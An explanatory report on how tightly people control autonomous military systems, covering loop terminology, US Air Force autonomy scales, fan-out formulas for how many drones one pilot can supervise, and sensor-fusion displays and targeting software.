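# Tight and Loose Coupling Between People and Autonomous Military Systems, and the Risk to Operators

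## The two relationships and where the distinction comes from

An autonomous military system is a machine or computer program that can choose between courses of action to pursue a goal people have given it. Armed forces use these systems in the air, on land, at sea and in computer networks. Some systems help a person throughout a task by reading sensors or suggesting what to do next. Others take an instruction and then work alone for long periods, often in places where commanders would rather not send people.

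The F-35 fighter is an example of the first arrangement. Its software merges readings from several sensors into one picture (sensor fusion), and the pilot's helmet shows the view all round the aircraft. The pilot still decides where to fly, what counts as a threat and whether to fire. An example of the second arrangement is an uncrewed jet that flies ahead of crewed fighters towards an enemy's missile batteries. A person gives it a goal, such as finding the enemy's radars, and limits, such as an area it must not leave. It may then receive nothing more because the enemy is jamming the radio link. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme aims at roughly this role. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, an article from a Defense Department information centre, treats these aircraft as an answer to China's growing ability to disrupt the data on which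 air operations depend.

### What the terms mean

Coupling is how much and how often a person and a machine depend on each other's actions to complete a task. In tight coupling, a person judges the machine's output continually or before each important act. In loose coupling, a person sets the goal and the limits, and the machine acts for long stretches without more human input. The operator is anyone who flies with, directs or supervises the system during a mission, such as a fighter pilot with an uncrewed escort or someone at a console a thousand miles away. Contested airspace is airspace where an enemy can shoot down aircraft and jam their communications and navigation.

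A more familiar vocabulary describes the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes its surroundings, acts and observes again. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives typical definitions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, which works only if events move slowly enough for that person to weigh the recommendation. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it, gives guidance and can stop it. This suits work that is too fast for human decisions or doesn't need approval at every step. With the human out of the loop, the machine receives at most some initial guidance, which may be appropriate where regular communication is impossible.

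The loop terms describe a person's authority over a machine, while coupling also includes how much the person uses that authority, so the two sets of terms only partly overlap. A person in the loop is tightly coupled to the machine, and a machine with nobody in or on the loop is loosely coupled to whoever launched it. A person on the loop can be either. A supervisor who redirects a drone every thirty seconds is tightly coupled to it, and one who glances at a status display twice an hour is loosely coupled, although both have the same authority to stop it.

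### The idea in US Air Force thinking

Much of the thinking behind the distinction comes from American air-power documents of the mid-2010s. In *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), Mica Endsley, then chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, and her office set out a scale of autonomy with several levels between none and full. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the next, the machine carries out what a person has decided, as a guided weapon does. Then come systems that fuse data into a picture of the situation, followed by decision aids, which list and rank possible courses of action. At the next level, supervisory control, the machine runs a whole function while a person sets goals and intervenes as needed; Endsley's office equated this with on-the-loop control. Full autonomy, the highest level, allows no human guidance or intervention.

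The example of full autonomy is surprising because it comes from a crewed aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter monitors for an impending crash throughout the flight and calculates possible escape paths. At the last possible instant, it takes control, steers the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot with the wings level. The pilot makes the other decisions, so it makes more sense to ask how tight the coupling is for a particular function than for the whole aircraft.

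The reverse case was also common in 2015. Pilots on the ground controlled most of the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft by hand or from one waypoint to the next, so the coupling was tight even though no one was aboard. Endsley's office called remote control and autonomy "orthogonal", meaning that a vehicle can have either one without the other. Taking the crew out of an aircraft protects them whether control over it is tight or loose.

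A separate scale in the same document measures how much detail the operator must supply. Under manual control, the operator does the work directly. Under programmable control, the operator enters settings for each task, and under playbook control, the operator chooses from ready-made sequences. Loose coupling requires the last type, goal-based control, in which the operator states an aim and the machine works out the steps.

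One reason for an air force to move towards that end of the scale is the prospect of fighting in contested airspace. American and British Predator and Reaper drones had flown over Afghanistan and Iraq, where nobody contested the airspace. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 article, argues that this kind of drone warfare would be much harder to sustain against a stronger opponent. Such an opponent has air defences that can shoot the drones down, and long-range links to distant operators are poorly suited to aerial combat. Endsley's office had foreseen more autonomous successors that could be used where people would be at high risk, where jamming made direct control unreliable, or where speed mattered. It also expected them to be useful in new kinds of warfare with swarms or with intelligent but expendable machines.

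### Collaboration, combat teaming, and autonomy "at rest" and "in motion"

Defense Department leaders were meanwhile looking for a "third offset", a technological answer to Russian and Chinese military advances. The first offset, in the 1950s, set tactical nuclear weapons against larger Soviet forces, and the second, from the 1970s, relied on stealth aircraft and precision weapons. In a speech in December 2015, Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, named five building blocks for the third. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), the second volume of the Air Force series, lists them with examples. The two that bear on coupling are human-machine collaboration, such as the F-35 helmet, and human-machine combat teaming, such as an Apache helicopter working with a Gray Eagle drone or a P-8 patrol aircraft with a Triton drone. The other three are learning systems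 that sift large amounts of data, equipment such as exoskeletons that assists people physically, and networked semi-autonomous weapons.

Greg Zacharias, who followed Endsley as chief scientist, had already drawn the line between those two more sharply in a 2016 slide briefing, also titled *Autonomous Horizons*. He divided human-machine collaboration into "decision-aiding" and "combat teaming". Decision-aiding included the F-35 helmet and the Pilot's Associate, an earlier project to build a software adviser for the cockpit. Combat teaming included people who team with autonomous platforms. This is probably the closest official forerunner of the contrast between tight and loose coupling. But the division depends on whether the machine has a vehicle of its own, so a helicopter crew and its drone would stay in the same category whether the crew steered the drone minute by minute or left it alone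 for an hour.

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Pentagon, proposed another division in its summer study on autonomy. Autonomy "at rest" operates in software, as in planning tools and expert advisory systems. Autonomy "in motion" operates in the physical world, as in robots and self-driving vehicles. This division does not correspond to tight and loose coupling, although the board's examples of software that advises people may suggest that autonomy "at rest" is tightly coupled. The board described both kinds as supporting human-machine collaboration. When Zacharias and colleagues applied the terms to Air Force missions, they put crewed cockpits under "in motion" and cyber operations under "at rest". Yet they most wanted the human operator out of the loop in cyber defence, because it demands responses in less than a thousandth of a second.

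| System | Person aboard? | At rest or in motion | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software that ranks options for a commander | No vehicle | At rest | Tight |
| Cyber defence that responds by itself | No vehicle | At rest | Loose |
| Sensor fusion in an F-35 | Yes | In motion | Tight |
| Ground-collision avoidance in an F-16 | Yes | In motion | Loose, for that one function |
| Drone that a remote pilot steers by hand | No | In motion | Tight |
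| Uncrewed jet with a goal and limits in defended airspace | No | In motion | Loose |

A scenario in the 2019 volume also shows how one machine can be both tightly and loosely coupled to people. An enemy's air defences keep American forces hundreds of miles away, and a strike force of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, possibly including uncrewed escorts called "loyal wingmen", fights its way in. Autonomous systems within the force update the picture of the threat and "propose (and manage)" attacks on the radars of long-range missiles. Proposing an attack leaves the decision with a person, which is tight coupling, but managing one may not. The scenario leaves unclear how far each attack would depend on a person's approval.

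Official language has tended to blur the distinction further by calling both relationships teaming. In November 2015, Zacharias described to Congress a vision of machines "seamlessly integrated with humans", Haux reported in *AF chief scientist testifies before Congress on autonomy in future defense systems*. He listed protecting airmen in dangerous places as one of the benefits, but a machine that protects airmen by going in their place may spend much of its time out of their reach. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) uses "human-machine teaming" (HMT) for both uncrewed vehicles and decision-support software. The think tank deliberately used the term broadly because it wanted the Defense Department to widen its definitions to include software with no physical form.

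None of these documents defines tight and loose coupling as a pair. The Air Force volumes and the Defense Science Board study are also advisory, and each carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent official policy. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a civil aviation report that the university research alliance ASSURE wrote for the Federal Aviation Administration (which has not adopted it as policy), does define both terms. In the report, a task is loosely coupled when each drone has an independent goal and can reach it without coordinating with the others, and tightly coupled when the drones must coordinate to achieve a common goal. In the loose example, one person supervises up to 100 autonomous delivery drones. In the tight example, one person supervises a team of up to eleven autonomous drones of different kinds that start fires from the air along a ridge. The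 terms therefore describe how much the drones depend on one another and do not specify how closely the person controls them.

The earlier definitions of tight and loose coupling are therefore working definitions. They draw on the Air Force's account of supervisory and goal-based control, and on the Defense Science Board's description of autonomy as delegating a decision to an entity that may act "within specific boundaries".

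### Two senses of "tightly coupled"

Research on teams uses the phrase differently, in a way that can reverse the military distinction. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, wrote that teams of people and autonomous machines are needed in situations that require "tightly coupled interactions". Later writers on loyal wingmen have cited them for the view that drones flying with fighters need such interactions. Yet planners want to send the same drones ahead with little human control, so either one of these views is wrong or the phrase has two meanings.

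The second explanation fits the text better. The sentence in Lyons and colleagues concerns teams in general. They discuss an autonomous wingman elsewhere, in a diagram that places machines by their autonomy, their interdependence with people and how human they seem. Paro, a companion robot in the form of a baby seal, seems quite human but has little autonomy or interdependence. Factory robots that pass work pieces back and forth with a person are highly interdependent and fairly autonomous. The autonomous wingman ranks high on all three. The researchers hypothesized these placements rather than measuring them, but the diagram shows that they saw no conflict between depending heavily on a machine and leaving it to act by itself.

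They illustrate the point with a pilot who trusts an autopilot without hesitation but recoils at the idea of a drone as wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines. The autopilot does a rigid, predictable job that the pilot can easily check, but working with the drone means giving up control and trusting it to help when needed. If the pilot continually monitors and second-guesses the drone, the cooperation breaks down.

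The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022) similarly separates interdependence from autonomy. It treats interdependence as part of what makes a group a team, and autonomy as a separate matter of whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has a great deal of autonomy for that one purpose, however much its controllers depend on it.

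"Tightly coupled" can mean that the person and the machine rely heavily on what the other does, or that the person closely controls what the machine does. (The sociologist Charles Perrow used the phrase in a third sense, for industrial systems in which one failure quickly sets off the next.) Suppose an uncrewed jet has to jam a radar at the minute a crewed fighter comes within range of the missiles. The fighter pilot's survival depends on the jamming, but the pilot may not have sent the jet an instruction for half an hour, so control is loose even though dependence is high. A remote pilot who steers a surveillance drone by hand from another continent has close control, but the pilot's safety does not depend on what the drone does. In the military distinction, "tight" and "loose" refer to control, meaning how much the machine's actions require a person's judgement. The reliance of each on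 the other is better called interdependence, and loosening control does not reduce it. Looser control may even make a failure more dangerous, because the person who relies on the machine has less chance to notice it.

### The claim about danger

This body of thought leads to a rule of thumb that control should be tight where human judgement matters most and looser where people would be in most danger. Both parts of the rule can be traced to the 2015 volume. The U.S. Air Force called human decision-making over the use of force a fundamental requirement. Endsley's office also expected airmen to accept more autonomy when there was less risk of bad consequences, such as harm to civilians, or when they could contain that risk by limiting the area in which the machine operates. On the second part, the office gave keeping airmen away from hostile fire as a reason to use more autonomy. The Defense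 Science Board likewise listed danger and intermittent communications among six operational problems that autonomy could ease.

These are predictions and recommendations, and the two halves concern the safety of different people. Hostile fire endangers the aircrew, while a badly chosen target endangers anyone near it, including friendly troops. The rule is easy to follow when only one of these risks is high, as it might be on a reconnaissance flight with an unarmed drone over open sea. It is unclear how to apply it to an attack on a missile battery in the middle of a city, where commanders have equally good reasons to keep aircrew away and to have a person look closely at what the weapon is about to hit.

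## How to measure coupling, and how many machines one person can supervise

Matching control to danger first requires a way to measure how tight the control is. Coupling can't be reliably judged by how autonomous the machine is, whether the person is in or on the loop, or how far apart the two are, although people often use these measures because they are easier to observe.

### Autonomy, loop position and distance

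A very capable machine can still be tightly coupled to a person. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, describes an imagined attack on enemy air defences by F-35s and MQ-28 Ghost Bats, which are uncrewed combat aircraft. The Ghost Bats hold formation, search for targets and classify what they find. When a new missile threat appears, they work out how the formation and sensors should change, but the mission commander in an F-35 must assess and authorise the change before they make it. A basic autopilot is less capable but can be loosely coupled to the pilot, who may not touch it for an hour on a quiet flight. It can hold an altitude but, as Penney, Olsen and Deptula point out in *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), it will not leave that altitude to avoid an oncoming aircraft.

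Whether a person is in or on the loop can also be a misleading guide to how tight the coupling is. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a simulation in which drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected. The operator was only on the loop, but the coupling was tight because a warning appeared 30 seconds before each arming and firing, and the operator had to judge each one. In another of Visser's scenarios, two F-35s lose contact with headquarters on their way to attack a fortified site. The pilots decide to go ahead and release long-range cruise missiles, which then adjust their own approach and aim point as the aircraft leave. The pilots are in the loop for the launch but not for what the missiles do afterward.

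Distance is also a poor guide to how tightly people and machines are coupled. Remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper are far from their pilots but under tight control. Penney's *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (2022) describes CCAs that will navigate, manage their sensors and carry out parts of a mission by themselves while their human commander flies nearby. Being close does make tight control easier to maintain, though a pilot with a good link doesn't have to use it. Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, suggested in January 2025 that an enemy was less likely to cut a drone off from a person in the next aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*.

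### Two frameworks for autonomy

*Beyond Pixie Dust*, published by the Mitchell Institute (an air-power think tank), addresses part of this problem by giving an aircraft three separate ratings instead of a single level of autonomy. Penney and colleagues divide a combat pilot's work into three categories and rate the aircraft from 1 to 5 in each. "Core" covers flying and navigating, "Mission" covers sensors, weapons and tactics, and "Teaming" covers cooperation with other aircraft. Levels 1 to 3 are automation, in which the machine follows fixed rules, and levels 4 and 5 are autonomy, in which the machine makes most of the decisions.

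They illustrate the boundary between levels 3 and 4 with an uncrewed aircraft trying to turn in behind an enemy. At level 3 it follows a set pattern, and if the enemy turns unexpectedly, the pattern no longer fits and the aircraft flies straight on. At level 4 it can start its turn early or choose another tactic. One of their sample aircraft is at level 4 for flying and navigating, level 2 for its mission and level 1 for teaming. Such a drone could find its own way across a battlefield, but a person would have to do much of the work with its sensors and weapons.

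The levels describe what a machine can do without help, which is different from what people let it do. Even at level 5, an aircraft that runs into trouble may send its human flight lead a plan to approve or adjust. An air force could buy a level 5 aircraft and still require a person to approve everything it did.

Visser, who writes from within the Australian Defence Force, separates ability from permission more clearly. He uses three categories: command autonomy (who may make a decision and who answers for it), functional autonomy (what the machine's own processes can do), and the operator's place in the control loop. In the Ghost Bat scenario, functional autonomy is high, but the F-35 commander keeps the authority and the responsibility. Visser would let software interpret data and propose actions for a commander who has lost touch with headquarters, as long as a person keeps the authority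 to judge and direct.

The Australian paper has no scale and relies on hypothetical cases. It is also partly an argument for keeping a person as the final decision-maker, so it is less useful for describing a machine that works without one. The American framework is more useful to an engineer deciding what to build, and the Australian one to a commander deciding what to delegate. Neither measures how many minutes pass before a person has to step in, which a squadron needs to know when deciding whether to give a pilot two drones or six.

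### Neglect tolerance and fan-out

Researchers on ground robots had worked out such a measure by the early 2000s. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich observed that a robot tends to perform worse the longer its user ignores it. Their example is a simple robot that travels in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Neglect tolerance (NT) is the time a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below the minimum its user has decided is acceptable.

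Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, paired this with interaction time (IT), the time a person is expected to need to bring the robot back to peak performance. While one robot works unattended, the person can attend to others. The number of others that fit into the gap is NT divided by IT, and adding one counts the original robot. The result is the fan-out, the largest number of machines one person can manage:

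fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can work for six minutes unattended and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 6/1 + 1 = 7.

The same two times give a rough measure of how tight the coupling is. Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's attention demand as IT / (IT + NT), the share of the user's time the robot takes up. For a vehicle steered by hand, NT is almost zero, so the demand is close to 1. For the six-minute drone, it is one seventh, or about 14%. Fan-out is 1 divided by this share.

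A machine can have a longer neglect tolerance without being better. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can raise neglect tolerance just by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts orders only as statements in formal logic, which could take so long to write that the user would have less free time than before. Crandall and colleagues expect neglect tolerance to fall as the surroundings become more cluttered or if the user sets a higher standard. For example, a drone that must stay within a hundred yards of its assigned position will need attention sooner than one that may wander by a mile.

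Neglect tolerance measures how loose the coupling can be before performance suffers. The actual coupling may be tighter or looser. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often stepped in before the robot had detected a problem, and they expected users who distrusted a robot to step in much sooner. Jamming, by contrast, can cut an operator off for longer than the machine's neglect tolerance, so that control becomes loose whether or not the machine is ready for it.

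Measuring coupling only by the operator's time also ignores the importance of particular acts. A drone might fly unattended for two hours and then need a person's approval to fire. Its attention demand would be very low, but it would be tightly coupled to its operator for the most important decision. A full description needs both the share of the operator's time and a list of the acts that a person must judge.

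### Waiting time

The basic formula assumes that a machine gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell objected that it often has to wait, either because the operator is busy with another machine or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They added this waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Adding one minute of waiting to the earlier example gives 6/(1 + 1) + 1 = 4. One person can now supervise at most four machines instead of seven, because each problem takes two minutes to clear instead of one. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as an upper limit on what a person could manage, not a prediction.

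They tried out the correction on 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience, though none had operated drones in service. Each person supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. There were two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time so that a strike lasting hours would fit. The participants used one of four versions of the planning software, with three people on each:

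- a table of times and targets;
- a graphical timeline;
- a timeline with suggestions for easing busy periods;
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

Once operators had turned to a drone with a problem, they took 82 seconds on average to deal with it. The average wait in a queue was 35 seconds, but the average wait because nobody had noticed a problem was 264 seconds. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a threatened area without redirecting it. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times for the busier session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. (The fall from seven machines to four in the worked example is 43%.)

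The fall was smallest with automatic firing, at 36%. That version should have removed most of the queues, but operators still missed problems. People who received suggestions struggled most, because they used their spare moments to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. There is stronger evidence that unnoticed problems caused more waiting than queues did, since they accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

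### What the formula leaves out

Even the corrected formula uses averages, but problems in combat tend to arrive together. If an enemy switches on a radar that threatens all seven drones, and each needs a minute of the operator's time, the last one waits six minutes. In the experiment, too, some of the worst queues formed late in a session, when several difficult changes of plan came at once.

The formula also assumes that the machines are identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none depends on how well another performs. Drones that coordinate an attack are not independent, because a delay to one can endanger the next. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot's neglect tolerance is long enough for the person to attend to the others. One drone that needs frequent attention can therefore make the whole team unmanageable,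 even if the rest need little.

An operator who supervises the maximum number of machines has no time to spare. In the six-minute example, seven drones take up all seven minutes of each seven-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator in the example could supervise four drones instead of seven, assuming no waiting. Crandall and colleagues add that people need a little time to catch up whenever they return to a robot, and its performance may keep falling while they do.

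For a fighter pilot, the formula's largest omission is the time needed to fly, watch for threats and perhaps fight, because it allocates all of the operator's working time to the machines. The table shows how the example changes if these other duties take half the pilot's time.

| Assumption | Calculation | Whole drones |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting, no other duties | 6/1 + 1 = 7 | 7 |
| One minute of waiting | 6/(1 + 1) + 1 = 4 | 4 |
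| No waiting, half the pilot's time on other duties | 7 × ½ = 3.5 | 3 |
| One minute of waiting and half the pilot's time on other duties | 4 × ½ = 2 | 2 |

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real aircraft. A pilot may also be able to loosen control during the busiest moments, though the drones could need attention just then.

### Experiments with larger groups

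The formula can also give too low a number, because it counts attention machine by machine, and an operator may be able to direct a whole group with one order. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied this in field exercises of the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme, run by the US military research agency DARPA at Army urban training sites. According to Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*, the commander of a swarm chose a "play", much as a quarterback does, and made small adjustments to it instead of driving each vehicle. Each exercise added vehicles, and the last had more than 100. Every ten minutes, the commanders reported their workload and how stressed or tired they felt.

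One person could supervise the swarm of 100 vehicles. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions, as Adams explained in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. When one play moves dozens of vehicles, the interaction time per vehicle is very short, and the number of separate groups matters more than the number of machines. The swarm commanders were also at a training site with no aircraft of their own to fly, so a few minutes of overload were easier to survive than they would be in a cockpit.

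Civilian evidence supports this. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) covers 60-minute trials in which pilots supervised many of the company Wing's delivery drones at once. Some trials were routine, and others included bad weather, one encounter with a crewed aircraft, or two overlapping encounters. Overall workload did not differ significantly between these conditions and generally stayed in the normal range. These results are too narrow to "debunk" the general theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, as the evaluation claims they do. Wing's drones fly themselves reliably, so their neglect tolerance is long, and the formula would also predict that one person could manage many of them. The drones also faced no attacks, and the researchers left the factors they expected to harm performance for a second phase.

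The number of machines would also change during a combat mission, as the enemy destroys some and others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 people online for two studies. Each participant watched seven-second clips of coloured drones moving across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7. The first study used swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two at a time. The second used swarms of 8 to 24 and included jumps of up to 16.

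After a small increase in swarm size, people tended to rate the workload the same as or lower than when the swarm had already been that size. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if the effort of watching the larger swarm had carried over. When the swarm changed by eight or more, these differences disappeared, and accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. If the pattern holds for military operators, a pilot who has just lost two of ten drones may not feel that the workload has eased. But the participants were members of the public doing a simple monitoring task, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most monitoring. They expect operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. They also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical because the limit depends on the task, the controls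 and how the swarm behaves.

Self-reported workload can also mislead, because people can feel comfortable while losing track of what is happening. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) used a measure that doesn't rely on the pilot's opinion. As they increased the number of drones under a pilot's control, they asked where particular drones were and timed how long the pilot's gaze took to respond. This comes closer to measuring the most damaging failure in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which was that operators didn't know a drone needed their attention.

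### How many CCAs per fighter?

The proposed number of CCAs per crewed aircraft has mostly grown. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, announced a plan for 1,000 CCAs, two for each of 300 F-35s and 200 future fighters. By September 2024 he was telling reporters that he had started with a range of three to five and that the service was now discussing "bigger numbers", Janes reported. In 2022 Penney had already cited industry studies that put the ratio at six or seven if the CCAs were tied to a single piloted aircraft, and possibly more if they supported the wider force. In October 2024 Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, said it was investing in technology to let the fighter control up to eight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*. Three months later its chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said the F-35 could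 already control that many.

These figures have different bases. Kendall assumed two per fighter to decide how many aircraft to buy. Lockheed's eight describes what its equipment can control, and the company hopes to sell that equipment. Kunkel did address workload in January 2025, when he said that the workable ratios were larger than the Air Force had expected and that fairly simple autonomy had reduced the pilot's workload enough to make them effective. But the exact number was classified, and he gave no workload figures.

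The fan-out formula gives the neglect tolerance each drone needs when one pilot supervises eight. Suppose again that the pilot can spend half the time on the drones, that each interaction takes 30 seconds and that no drone ever waits. With three drones, each would need a neglect tolerance of two and a half minutes. With eight, each would need seven and a half. A drone that is holding formation or flying a planned route might easily go that long without attention. This seems less likely in an air battle, where targets and threats can change within seconds, unless the pilot can direct several drones with one order.

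Simulators offer some evidence that pilots can cope. Naval Aviation News (2026) describes a demonstration in which F-35 pilots controlled several CCAs with touch-screen tablets in the US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment. In July 2026 Kendall described Air Force simulations in which pilots in cockpits fought simulated enemies. Defense News' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) quotes him as saying that the side with CCAs was winning heavily and "not losing any manned fighters". That suggests the pilots could manage enough drones to benefit from them. But Kendall had promoted the programme while in office, and he gave no ratio of drones to pilots, number of trials or measure of workload, so the result doesn't show how many drones would overload a pilot.

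Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, was less reassuring that December. He told a training and simulation conference that operators in general already faced a mental load that was "literally overwhelming" them. On CCAs, he warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. He wanted the pilot's choices to be as intuitive as using a phone, which is complex inside but simple to operate, and did not propose fewer drones per pilot.

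The fan-out formula does not cover most of his concern because it measures the time a person spends correcting a machine. A CCA that needs no instructions for ten minutes would hardly burden the pilot by this formula, even if it sent the pilot sensor data throughout. This may also explain how Kunkel and Cropsey could both be right, because giving orders to drones may have become easier while making sense of what they report has not.

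Trevithick found it unclear how many CCAs the Air Force now expects one person to manage, and noted that earlier proposals ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. The Air Force has already ordered two designs into production. The first pilots due to control CCAs from the air fly the F-22, a single-seat fighter, so no second crew member will be there to watch the drones while the pilot fights.

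## Tight coupling: machines that help people read sensors and decide

Cropsey's worry that pilots will be overwhelmed by data is also the main reason for building tightly coupled systems. Radars, cameras and radio receivers collect far more data than anyone can read, so software selects, combines and ranks it before a person decides what to do. The person makes the final decision, but only about what the software has passed on.

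### From a radar echo to a decision

*Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025), a briefing from the Air Force Institute of Technology, proposes a cockpit display to help fighter pilots decide whether an approaching aircraft is an enemy, a task that armed forces call combat identification. Many systems that combine sensor data go through similar steps.

The radar receives echoes from the aircraft, the ground and rain, mixed with its own electrical noise. Software discards anything weaker than a set threshold. The pilot can check that the radar works and where it is pointing, but can't see the discarded echoes, one of which might have come from a stealthy aircraft. The software then links successive echoes into a track, a moving point with a height, speed and direction. The pilot can check whether the track moves as an aircraft would, but can't see echoes that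 the software discarded because they fitted no track.

Next, the software for each sensor estimates how strongly that sensor's data suggest a friendly, neutral or enemy aircraft. The pilot can compare this estimate with other knowledge, such as whether an airliner is due, but the software can't report a type of aircraft that its designers left out. In the next step, called fusion, the software works out which readings from different sensors belong to the same aircraft and merges them into one symbol on the display. It may mistakenly merge two aircraft flying close together, and a pilot who sees only the resulting symbol has little chance of noticing.

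Finally, the software calculates an overall confidence for each identity and recommends the most likely one, perhaps without showing the others. The pilot can accept the recommendation, reject it or look for more evidence, for example by turning a camera towards the aircraft.

The confidence figure can hide a great deal. Couch and Miller use a method called subjective logic, which divides each sensor's opinion into belief that the aircraft is an enemy (b), disbelief (d) and ignorance (u). The three add up to 1. They cite a rule by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang that combines two opinions and gives more weight to the sensor with less ignorance:

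k = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / k

u = u₁u₂ / k

The formula for d has the same form as the one for b. Suppose the radar gives 0.6 for belief, 0.1 for disbelief and 0.3 for ignorance, while an infrared sensor gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The sensors contradict each other, and the combined result is 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. Two sensors that each gave equal belief and disbelief, at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, would produce the same result. A pilot who sees only the combined figures can't tell these cases apart. Ignorance has dropped from 0.3 to 0.18, so the result looks more certain than either sensor's reading, even though the two disagree.

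Couch and Miller's display deals with this by showing each sensor's result beside the overall one. In one of their examples, the overall result is "enemy" although some of the evidence points to a neutral aircraft, and the pilot can decide which sensors to rely on. They describe the pilot as in the loop for the final identification but on the loop for the sensors, the fusion and the recommendation. In most tightly coupled systems, people probably control the last step closely and only supervise the earlier ones.

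### In the cockpit

The Pilot's Associate, which DARPA funded from the 1980s, was an early attempt to take this process from sensing to advice. Its linked programs assessed the situation, monitored the aircraft's condition and planned routes and tactics. Another program tried to infer the pilot's intentions so the display could show relevant information. The project produced demonstrations but no advisory system that fighter pilots used in service.

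The F-35 gives the pilot less advice but merges more data, combining input from its radar, its infrared cameras and its receivers for enemy radar signals. It also exchanges tracks with other F-35s. The combined picture saves the pilot from comparing several screens, but makes them dependent on data fusion that nobody could redo by hand in flight. Sharing tracks can expose a mistake when another aircraft has a better view, but it can also spread the mistake to several cockpits.

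Pilots may refuse help altogether. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in DARPA tests several years ago, one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could do anything because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### Drone video and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Software marks objects such as vehicles in each frame, and an analyst decides what they are and whether they matter. The analyst can easily check a marked object by looking at it, but checking the hours of video in which the software marked nothing is much harder, because the analyst would have to do the work the software was supposed to save.

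The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines such detections with other data to help staff find and choose targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) summarises others' reports of its use. With about twenty people, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the system to give senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

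These figures cover speed and staffing, but not the share of proposed targets that were wrong or how often anyone rejected one. If twenty people handle as many targets as two thousand did, each is responsible for as many as a hundred people were before, so the quality of their checking matters more.

### Battle management and the DASH experiments

Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces from a command post or a radar aircraft. They judge which threats matter, which weapon to use and how a strike should unfold. The Air Force has tested software for this work in a series of tests in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a military coding team build tools in a week or two, and battle managers try them in a simulated battle. The series fits Air Force doctrine from April 2025, which makes human-machine teaming the service's way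 of using AI, according to Aerospace America.

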